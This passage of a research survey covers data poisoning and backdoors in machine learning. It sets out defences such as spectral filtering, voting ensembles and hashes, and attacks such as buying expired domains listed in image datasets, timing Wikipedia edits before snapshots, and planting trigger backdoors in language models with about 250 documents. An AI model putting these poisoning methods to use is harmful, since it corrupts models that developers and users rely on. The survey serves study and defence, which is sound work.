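Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the honest data, the test data and the details of training. When the developer used a different loss function or stopped training early, the loss filter reduced the damage considerably, but the other filters did not. The poison was also not clean-label, and a person might have noticed it at once, because its word counts need not correspond to any readable email. The experiments therefore refute the assumption about unusual poison only for automatic filters, but those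 are the only kind that a developer can run on a very large dataset.

### Spectral signatures

These filters examine the input itself, but Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, examined the features that a neural network computes from it. A trigger may change only a single pixel, but it predicts the attacker's label perfectly, so a network that learns the backdoor has to amplify the trigger until it outweighs everything else in the image. In the network's later layers, poisoned images should then lie apart from the honest ones with the same label.

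The method has these steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the features R(x_i) that a late layer of the network produces for each.
3. Subtract the average feature vector R̂ from each of them.
4. Find the direction v in which the resulting vectors vary most, using SVD.
5. Give each example the outlier score ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average along that direction.
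6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Tran and colleagues tested this filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. They put a small coloured mark on images from one class, labelled them as another class and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set, or about 0.5% or 1% of all images. In one run with 250 poisoned images, the network classified 99.8% of marked test images as horses. The filter removed all 250, and the retrained network made this mistake on 1.0% of marked test images, compared with 0.8% for a network trained without poisoned images. Accuracy on unmarked images stayed between 92% and 93%.

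The filter did worst in the run with the weakest backdoor, where the attack success rate was only 74% and 57 of the 250 poisoned images escaped, presumably because the network had amplified that trigger less. The success rate still fell to 2% after retraining, because 57 images were too few to install the backdoor again. Tran and colleagues found nothing useful when they applied the method directly to the pixels.

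The developer must guess how much poison there is and does not know which class contains it. A developer who expects up to 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 therefore has to remove 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. The dataset is large enough to lose that many.

### Why a small share leaves no signature

The filter finds poison only if the poison affects the direction of greatest variation, and this depends on its share of the class. Suppose a share ε of the examples with one label is malicious, and the average features of the malicious examples lie at a distance Δ from those of the honest ones. The overall average then lies between the two, at a distance εΔ from the honest average and (1 − ε)Δ from the malicious one. Along the line that joins them, this separation adds the following to the variance:

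(1 − ε) · (εΔ)² + ε · ((1 − ε)Δ)² = ε(1 − ε)Δ²

For small ε, the added variance is roughly proportional to the share of poison. If the honest features have variance 1 in that direction, the poison doubles it when Δ = 1/√(ε(1 − ε)). Tran and colleagues require a larger Δ to prove that the method separates the two groups. Their condition is Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance in any direction within either group.

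| Malicious share of the class | Distance that doubles a variance of 1 | Distance that the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 77 |
| 0.001% | 316 | 775 |

The distances are in standard deviations of the honest data. A trained network can plausibly place poisoned examples three or even ten standard deviations from the rest, but 316 is much less plausible. To learn the backdoor, the network only has to separate poisoned examples from honest ones, and the distance needed does not grow as the poison becomes rarer.

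A language model's pretraining data is not divided into classes. If 250 malicious documents were hidden among 100 million, they would have to lie about 630 standard deviations from the mean to double the variance. The direction of greatest variation would almost certainly reflect an ordinary difference between documents, such as their language. A developer could sort the documents into small groups so that the poison made up a larger share of one group, but would have to guess which grouping would put the malicious documents together.

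A large share of poison is not always enough for detection either. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), correctly labelled poison made up more than a tenth of the class, with 100 malicious images among about 800. Given the poisoned class, the spectral method flagged 135 images. It found none of the poison for most pairs of classes, and almost half for one pair. The malicious images lay too close to the honest ones, so Δ was small.

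Researchers have since tried the method on models that process program code. The attacks in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) succeeded 100% of the time even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. With so little poisoned data, it must lie ten standard deviations from the clean data to double the variance.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

A certified defence does not have to recognise the poison at all. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limited how much of the final result any one example can affect:

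1. Split the training data into k parts. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part according to its content alone. For images, the formula was the sum of the pixel values, divided by k, with the remainder giving the number of the part.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Classify a new input by letting the k models vote.

A malicious example is assigned to one part and can influence only the model trained on that part, so it changes at most one vote. It cannot move other examples to different parts, because each example's assignment depends only on its own content. The proof also requires training to be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random numbers.

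Suppose 1,000 models classify an image, with 700 votes for "ad" and 300 for "not an ad". In the worst case, each malicious example turns a vote for "ad" into a vote for "not an ad", which narrows the gap of 400 by two. After 199 additions the result is 501 to 499, and "ad" still wins. After 200 it is a tie, which goes to the class listed first. The prediction therefore withstands 199 or 200 insertions, depending on the order of the classes. In general, if n_c models vote for the winning class c and n_c' for another class c', the number of insertions or deletions that the prediction withstands is

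ρ = the smallest value, over all other classes c', of ⌊ (n_c − n_c' − t) / 2 ⌋

where t is 1 if c' would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

The developer does not need clean data to use this guarantee. If the models behind the 700 to 300 vote were trained on data containing up to 199 malicious examples, the same calculation shows that removing those examples would not change the result. The guarantee also applies to each prediction separately, so it can rule out a targeted attack on a particular image, whereas the bound by Steinhardt and colleagues concerns the average loss.

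The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this holds only if the trigger does not cause models trained on clean data to misclassify inputs. If it does, the vote is wrong even without poisoning, and the guarantee means only that it would stay wrong.

### What the guarantee costs

Using more models allows a larger margin but leaves each model with less training data. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on three image datasets. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still certain to be labelled correctly.

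| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
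| German traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting works well on the digits because even a model trained on 20 images is right about half the time, and the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 50 models is about 22 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network that Tran and colleagues trained, though that network also had a different design. The vote protects half of the test images against nine malicious training images, or 0.018% of the training data. Splitting the data among more models reduces both accuracy and protection, because weaker models agree less often.

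Nine is also fewer than the 50 blended images in the attack by Shafahi and colleagues. The guarantee is a minimum, so the voting models might withstand that attack in practice, but the proof does not cover it.

The result is much better if the attacker can change only labels, as when a developer supplies trustworthy images and pays strangers to label them. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and uses labels only from its own part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89% accurate, and its predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 false training labels. An earlier certified method withstood 175. But 392 is only 0.8% of the training labels, and a few colluding workers can supply more than that.

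### Why the method does not suit language-model pretraining

Even if all k models agree, the vote can withstand at most k/2 malicious examples. Souly and colleagues used 250 malicious documents in their experiments. Withstanding that many would take at least 500 language models if the vote were unanimous, or at least 1,250 if it split 70 to 30.

The model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens of text. Dividing that text among 1,250 models would give each 8.8 billion tokens. If the developer shrank the models in proportion, each would have about 416 million parameters. Voting can cancel out scattered mistakes, as it does with the digits, but it cannot add an ability that none of the small models has. If the developer kept the models at full size, each would have far too little text to learn from, and every answer would require running all 1,250.

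Text generation also makes the votes less decisive. A picture has one correct class, but a sentence usually has many acceptable next words, so the votes would spread over several of them and leave a small margin. A 500-token answer needs 500 rounds of voting, and if the poison changes the result of one round, all the later tokens may change too.

### Improvements since 2020

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives stronger guarantees than simple partitioning by splitting the data into smaller parts and using each part to train several models. A malicious example then reaches several models, but some of them may already be voting for the attacker's class, so the attacker gains nothing by affecting them. Other variants train the models on random, overlapping samples, which gives a guarantee that holds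 only with high probability. Still others aim to protect many predictions at once against a single poisoned dataset.

The voting itself may leave little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n honest examples to get a prediction right, no defence on a dataset of N examples can withstand more than about N/n malicious ones. If this is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns from as few examples as possible.

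The conjecture implies that common knowledge is easier to protect than rare facts. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million documents, so a learner needs about a million documents to come across it. In a corpus of 100 million, a defence could protect that fact against only about 100 malicious documents, ignoring constant factors. For something a model can learn from 1,000 documents, the limit would be about 100,000 malicious documents.

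A developer can reduce n by starting from a pretrained model that already has good general features. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) addresses the stage in which the developer adapts this model to a new task. However, a guarantee for the adaptation data does not cover poison from pretraining.

Work on other kinds of proof continues. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. This can find the worst possible attack exactly, whereas other methods only bound it. Such problems quickly become hard to solve as they grow. In 2017, the integer solver that Steinhardt and colleagues used to look for poison could not handle the 25,000 IMDB reviews. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) focuses on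 backdoors and bases its guarantees on f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ.

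## Expired domains and Wikipedia edits, 2021–2024

Most research on poisoning neural networks assumed that the attacker could place examples in the training set. For datasets collected from the web, this left open how few examples an attacker would need and how they could get them in. Carlini and Terzis (2021) addressed the first question in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, using models that learn from images and their captions. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) addressed the second in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, and found that anyone with $60 could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in a dataset of 400 million.

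### Three images among three million

CLIP, an image model from 2021, learned from captioned images that its developers took from the web without human review. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training moves the embedding of each image closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled photographs of cats or dogs.

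Carlini and Terzis wanted the model to give one particular image a false label, such as "basketball". They added copies of the image to the training set, each with a different caption about basketball, taken from the existing dataset by searching for that word. Training can reduce the loss by moving the image's embedding towards the captions' embeddings or by moving the captions' embeddings towards the image's, but only the first helps the attacker. The captions have to vary so that moving one image embedding is simpler than moving many caption embeddings.

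To plant a backdoor, they instead used many different images, each with the same small checkerboard patch in one corner and a caption naming the attacker's chosen class.

They trained the models on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million image–caption pairs. With three poisoned pairs, or 0.0001% of the total, 40% of the models gave the chosen image the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels. A backdoor attack with 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01%, had a 50% success rate. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on ordinary images. Removing duplicate images would not stop the attack, because it worked just as well when each copy had a little random noise added.

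On a second dataset with 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. That was half the success rate on the first dataset, with five times as many poisoned pairs. Carlini and Terzis concluded that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that attacks need only a fixed number of poisoned pairs. The datasets also differed in ways other than size.

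These models are small and old by today's standards. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes later attacks that optimise the trigger, as well as versions for federated learning.

Carlini and Terzis assumed that the attacker supplies both the image and the caption. A website owner can do that, but would have to guess which sites a dataset's builder will crawl.

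### Buying addresses that a dataset already lists

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption, and every user downloads the images separately. Storing the images would be expensive (the largest dataset would take up several hundred terabytes), and distributing them would raise privacy and copyright problems. The images at those addresses can change after the list is published.

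Carlini and colleagues described an attack that uses this gap:

1. The maintainer finds an image on a website, and publishes its address and caption.
2. The site's owner stops paying for the domain name, and the registration lapses.
3. The attacker buys the domain and puts a different image at the listed address.
4. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the attacker's image with the original caption.

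They called this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and later users see different versions of the same dataset. Official guidance has since adopted the term. The attacker no longer has to guess what a crawler will collect, because the list is public, or know when anyone will download it, because the new owner of a domain controls it for as long as the registration lasts. Criminals already bought expired domains for other purposes, such as taking over the email addresses attached to them.

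The swap also happens after the maintainer has filtered the data. The builders of LAION-400M, a dataset of 408 million images, used CLIP to filter their image–caption pairs, but they could only check the images online at the time. A user who ran the same filter again after downloading might catch some images that don't match their captions, but Carlini and colleagues did not test this.

To find out how much of each dataset an attacker could buy, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found that it did not exist, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains that belonged to resellers, who tend to charge a lot and sell slowly. They assumed that the attacker would start with the domains that offered the most images per dollar.

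| Dataset | Images (millions) | Released | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 0.06 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 0.10 | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2.6 | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 3.3 | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
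| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Carlini and colleagues give the range for $1,000 as 0.02% to 0.79%, which does not match these figures.)

An attacker gets the most images per dollar from the first few expired domains. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought domains hosting about 41,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, the same share Carlini and Terzis had needed for a backdoor.

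Older datasets contain more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total. The maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the images, so some domains from early in the collection had expired before they released the dataset.

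### Who was still downloading the images

The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out how many people still download them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and recorded the requests. They answered with a standard "not found" reply.

About 15 million requests came in each month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. To count as a download of a dataset, the requests from one internet address had to meet two conditions:

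- They covered at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains, with at least one image from each of the six domains.
- At least half of that address's requests to the purchased domains were for images in the dataset.

For CC-3M, these conditions reduced 2,401 IP addresses to 64. The counts are probably too low, since they exclude anyone who spread a download over several addresses. Most of the remaining addresses also requested the images in the order of the published list. That order is random, so requests that follow it are hard to explain except as a download of the dataset.

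CC-3M had at least 29 downloads a month and LAION-400M at least ten. Across all the datasets, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned over six months, although they also write that the server ran for twelve months. People rarely downloaded the datasets with over a billion images in full, but used them to build smaller collections, which would have inherited any poisoned addresses.

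### Poisoning without control of the captions

An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, because they are part of the published list. But the attacker can choose domains with images whose captions already contain the word the attacker wants.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten classes of object, such as "apple", and for each class found 1,000 images with that word in the caption, all on buyable domains that together cost no more than $1,000. They replaced each set of images with 1,000 copies of a single picture of something else and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model gave six of the ten pictures the attacker's label. The 1,000 copies of each picture made up 0.00025% of the image–caption pairs (an appendix gives 0.000025%, too low by a factor of ten).

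In a second test, the researchers tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter mistake a harmless picture for an unsafe one. The image generator's filter uses CLIP embeddings to block pornographic and other unsafe pictures. The researchers took 1,000 images whose captions the dataset's maintainers had marked as unsafe and replaced each image with the harmless picture. The attack worked for nine of ten harmless pictures.

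The success rates of 60% and 90% are rough, since each comes from ten pictures in one model. Training on 400 million images was so expensive that all 20 attacks had to share a single run, with about 20,000 poisoned images in total, or 0.005% of the data. Carlini and colleagues tried only 1,000 poisoned images per picture, so the experiment doesn't establish how many an attacker needs. It does show that an attacker on a small budget can succeed without writing any captions.

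### No sign of real use

Anyone could have carried out this attack for years before the paper appeared, so Carlini and colleagues looked for traces of it. They searched for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset was released.

They had the original images for CC-3M. Among the domains with more than ten images, only one had both a new owner and visibly different images. It belonged to a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which counted any change to an image file, added two more domains. Both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse temporarily and re-encoded their images.

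The search of LAION-400M was less thorough. By August 2022, 183 million of the dataset's images had changed, spread over 4.2 million domains. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. This makes widespread abuse unlikely, but they could easily have missed an attacker who replaced only a thousand images on a few domains, or one who served poisoned images for a few weeks between their two downloads of the data.

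### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second attack, frontrunning poisoning, requires only brief control of a page. Wikipedia has a large influence on language models. It supplied over 75% of the words in the training data for BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger collection. But volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would rarely reach a training set.

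Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so developers download snapshots instead. At the time of the study, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, made these on the 1st and 20th of each month. A malicious edit enters a snapshot if it is online when the snapshot program reaches the article, and later corrections do not remove it from that snapshot.

Making a snapshot of the English Wikipedia took nearly a day, so the attacker had to know when the program would reach a particular article. Carlini and colleagues found that this was easy to predict. The program divided the articles, sorted by number, among several parallel workers, and each worker went through its articles in order at a steady speed that hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. Wikimedia also published the starting times. The attacker could therefore estimate the capture time t of an article as

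t ≈ start of this snapshot + (capture time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

If the program reached an article 5 hours and 20 minutes into the last snapshot, and the new snapshot starts at 2:00, the attacker should expect it to reach that article at about 7:20.

Wikimedia did not publish the capture times of past snapshots, but they can be estimated from the public edit history. Suppose the last snapshot includes an edit made to article 500 at 3:10 but not an edit made to article 510 at 3:25. The snapshot program must have reached article 500 after 3:10 and article 510 before 3:25. If one worker handled both, it reached all the articles between them within those 15 minutes. Carlini and colleagues fitted a straight line through many such intervals for each worker. Their estimates of past capture times were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and their predictions for the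 next snapshot were mostly within about 30 minutes of the estimates they later made from that snapshot's edits.

### Where the figure of 6.5% comes from

An attacker needs to edit an article before the snapshot captures it, but not so early that volunteers have time to undo the edit. To measure how fast volunteers react, Carlini and colleagues searched the comments on all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for phrases typically used when undoing an edit. About 35% of these corrections came more than half an hour after the edit they undid, and 32% came after more than an hour.

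They then calculated what share of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot if the attacker made one edit to each article, at a fixed interval *a* before or after its predicted capture time:

share(a) = average over all articles of (1 if the edit is certain to be in time, otherwise 0) × (chance that the edit survives until the latest possible capture time)

Suppose the program reached an article at some point between 10:00 and 10:40. An edit made at 9:50 counts as in time, but it has to survive for 50 minutes, until 10:40, and has about a one-in-three chance of doing so. An edit made at 10:05 counts as a failure, although the program might have reached the article after that.

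With the best choice of *a*, the share was 6.5% of articles. This is far below 32% because the formula assumes the worst about both kinds of failure. The formula also leaves out second attempts on the same article and edits that nobody ever undoes, such as subtle falsehoods. But Carlini and colleagues raised the figure by choosing *a* with hindsight. An attacker who tried to edit every article would also soon run into Wikipedia's limits and bans, so nobody could have altered 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice. The figure is more useful as a cautious estimate of the chance that a single well-timed edit gets through, which is enough for an attacker who cares about a few articles.

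Many smaller Wikipedias were easier targets. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher share than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Snapshots of smaller Wikipedias take less time and change less from one to the next, so capture times are easier to predict. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

For ethical reasons, Carlini and colleagues did not edit Wikipedia. They also did not train a language model on altered articles, so their estimate covers how often malicious text would enter the data but not how it would affect a model.

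### Hashes that detect a changed image

Cryptographic hashes offer a simple remedy for split-view poisoning. When the maintainer first collects an image, a program computes its hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. The maintainer publishes the hash with the image's web address. After downloading the image, the user computes the hash again and discards the image if the two hashes differ.

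The check works equally well whether one image among a billion has been replaced or a million have, because it doesn't have to recognise poison. A hash gives the user information from outside the data, which Kearns and Li's theorem implies a defender needs. However, the hash can prove only that the image is the one the maintainer saw. If an attacker published a malicious image before the maintainer collected it, the hash will match.

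Hash checks reject many harmless images, because websites often change images for ordinary reasons, such as saving them in a different size or format. Carlini and colleagues compared the CC-3M images of 2018 with those at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The check would therefore reject 62% of the images that were still available, and almost certainly very few of those were poisoned.

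Perceptual hashes would keep more of the data, because they stay nearly the same when an image is only resized or re-encoded. The maintainers of COYO-700M published such hashes. But an attacker can adjust a malicious image until its hash matches the original's, so perceptual hashes detect accidental changes much better than deliberate ones.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION datasets) added cryptographic hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download program behind about three quarters of the requests they had recorded. The check is optional, and they report that many people would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each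 could check them.

MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets released in 2023 after the first version of the paper, still had no cryptographic hashes as of 2024. In each, at least 0.01% of the images were on domains that an attacker could buy for $1,000.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference in 2024 objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing, so it exposes no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that the protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. They compared the attack to well-known software vulnerabilities that remain dangerous because programmers often leave out the available fixes. Turning the protection on discards two thirds of CC-3M, which supports their reply because it gives users a good reason to leave it off.

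### Changing the timing of snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to protect Wikipedia snapshots.

The first defence is to capture the articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker then can't predict when the program will reach an article and has to keep the malicious text online throughout. Volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to undo vandalism, so if the snapshot took 24 hours, an edit would be online for about a tenth of that time. The researchers calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles. The remaining 10.5% can't be compared with the 6.5% they estimated for the attack itself to judge how much random order would help, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate and the 10.5% is based on a simple average. An attacker could also use Sybil accounts to restore the text each time a volunteer removed it.

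The second method is to delay the snapshot's release and first apply any corrections made since it was taken. Only corrections by trusted editors would count, because attackers could otherwise use the delay to delete good text. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. But users would get slightly older data, and Wikimedia would have to decide which editors to trust. Neither method works against an edit that looks correct to a human reader, and both are weaker for articles and languages with few active volunteers.

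Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper appeared. Wikimedia has since changed how it makes snapshots, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 the foundation decided to publish a new kind of export and stop the mid-month snapshots, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket on its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. It marked the old full-text snapshots as deprecated, and *Wikimedia Downloads*, the page that offers the files, now directs users to the new exports. The reason given in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* is that the new system lets the foundation guarantee a level of service.

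The new exports draw on a central table of every page's current version, which Wikimedia updates daily (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). Attackers may therefore no longer be able to time an edit by an article's place in the queue. But an export that copies all pages at one regular time could be even easier to predict. Monthly publication gives an attacker fewer chances, though each snapshot stays the latest for longer. The tickets mention neither a random order nor a waiting period for corrections. Wikimedia has no plans to retire the old system's file of current articles and templates, which is an obvious choice for anyone who wants only the encyclopedia's text.

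Each new export comes with SHA-256 hashes of its files, which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes as a way to verify downloads. The hashes protect against changes made after publication, but not against a malicious edit that was online when the export was captured, because the published hash is that of a file already containing the edit.

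### Web pages without a trusted original

Neither remedy is enough for Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many language-model developers use. There is no trusted first copy of these pages to compare with, and no editors watch over the whole web. Legitimate owners may rewrite their pages completely at any time, and on many sites strangers can add text, for example in comments.

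Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them, but they do not develop the idea further. Such a rule would probably also remove a lot of legitimate data, because much of the web's rarer information appears on only one site.

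## How many poisoned documents a language model needs, 2023–2026

An attacker who can buy expired domains or edit Wikipedia still needs to know how much malicious text it takes to change a language model's behaviour. Until 2025, most researchers expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look hard to poison.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in both a small model and one more than 20 times larger. Experiments from 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. But the number needed depends heavily on what the model has to learn, and 250 documents had no effect for one dangerous behaviour.

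### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

The first results come from models that developers have long since replaced. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked T5 during the part of post-training in which a model learns from example instructions and answers. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, as few as 100 poisoned examples made the model treat phrases the attacker chose as negative. Souly and colleagues add that neither this study nor similar ones measured how the attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, and that many reported only the percentage of data that was poisoned.

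Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, moved the attack to pretraining. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and gave the attacker 0.1% of the tokens. They then turned the models into assistants in two steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers. The attacker knew nothing about either step, and wrote the poison as conversations in the formats of five other assistants. Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks:

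- Denial of service makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger. It survived both steps, and some models then produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger.
- Context extraction makes the model repeat its prompt, which may include confidential instructions. It survived, and in models with more than a billion parameters it leaked more than a handwritten request for the prompt did.
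- Belief manipulation makes the model prefer one product to another, or give a wrong answer to a factual comparison. It needs no trigger, so it affects every user who asks. It survived too.
- Jailbreaking makes the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Post-training removed this effect, although the trigger still often made the answers incoherent.

The denial-of-service attack was about as strong with 0.01% of tokens poisoned as with 0.1%, and at 0.001% it still clearly worked after post-training.

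Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the open model they copied. But they assumed that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which nobody could do in practice. Their experiment also couldn't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of malicious tokens, because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% always meant a million malicious tokens.

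### 250 documents in models of every size

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by keeping the number fixed as the training set grew. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much data. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

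The attack again used a denial-of-service backdoor. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary.

To test whether the attack worked, the researchers gave each model 300 openings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token, so random text scores very high. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because a rise that large means the text is noticeably degraded.

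The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Training tokens per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
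| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion |

The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for all model sizes overlapped throughout, so after training on half of those documents, a large model behaved much like a small one. This is stronger evidence than the final scores alone because it compares the models at many counts of poisoned documents.

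The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents for this behaviour and this way of writing the poison, and may differ for others. Zhang and colleagues' attack still worked with a million poisoned tokens, about 2.4 times the 420,000 in these 250 documents, so the two studies roughly agree when the poison is measured in tokens instead of percentages.

### Switching from English to German

Producing gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point, which was possible because its developers had published its intermediate states. In each poisoned example, a German translation replaced the 300 tokens after the trigger.

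The poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5% of examples. Runs with a low rate processed much more clean data before reaching a given number of poisoned examples, but attack success rates were similar when that number was the same. The model still answered in English without the trigger.

Each training step used a batch of 1,024 examples. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in a batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that the attack requires a certain number of successive steps that include poison, and that extra poisoned examples within a step add little. A real attacker's documents would rarely share a batch.

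In another test, they trained three intermediate checkpoints of Pythia on batches of only poisoned examples. The checkpoint from near the end of pretraining had been trained on about four times as much clean data as the earliest one, but all three needed about four batches for the attack to reach a high success rate. Four batches contain roughly 4,100 poisoned examples, 16 times as many as the 250 documents, although packing the poison so densely probably raised the number needed.

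Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor. After five poisoned batches, the attack's success rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and part of the effect remained when pretraining ended. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few runs to explain the pattern. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too, but clean training soon stopped this. A backdoor planted early in training may therefore be weaker but harder to discover by accident.

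### The same test in fine-tuning

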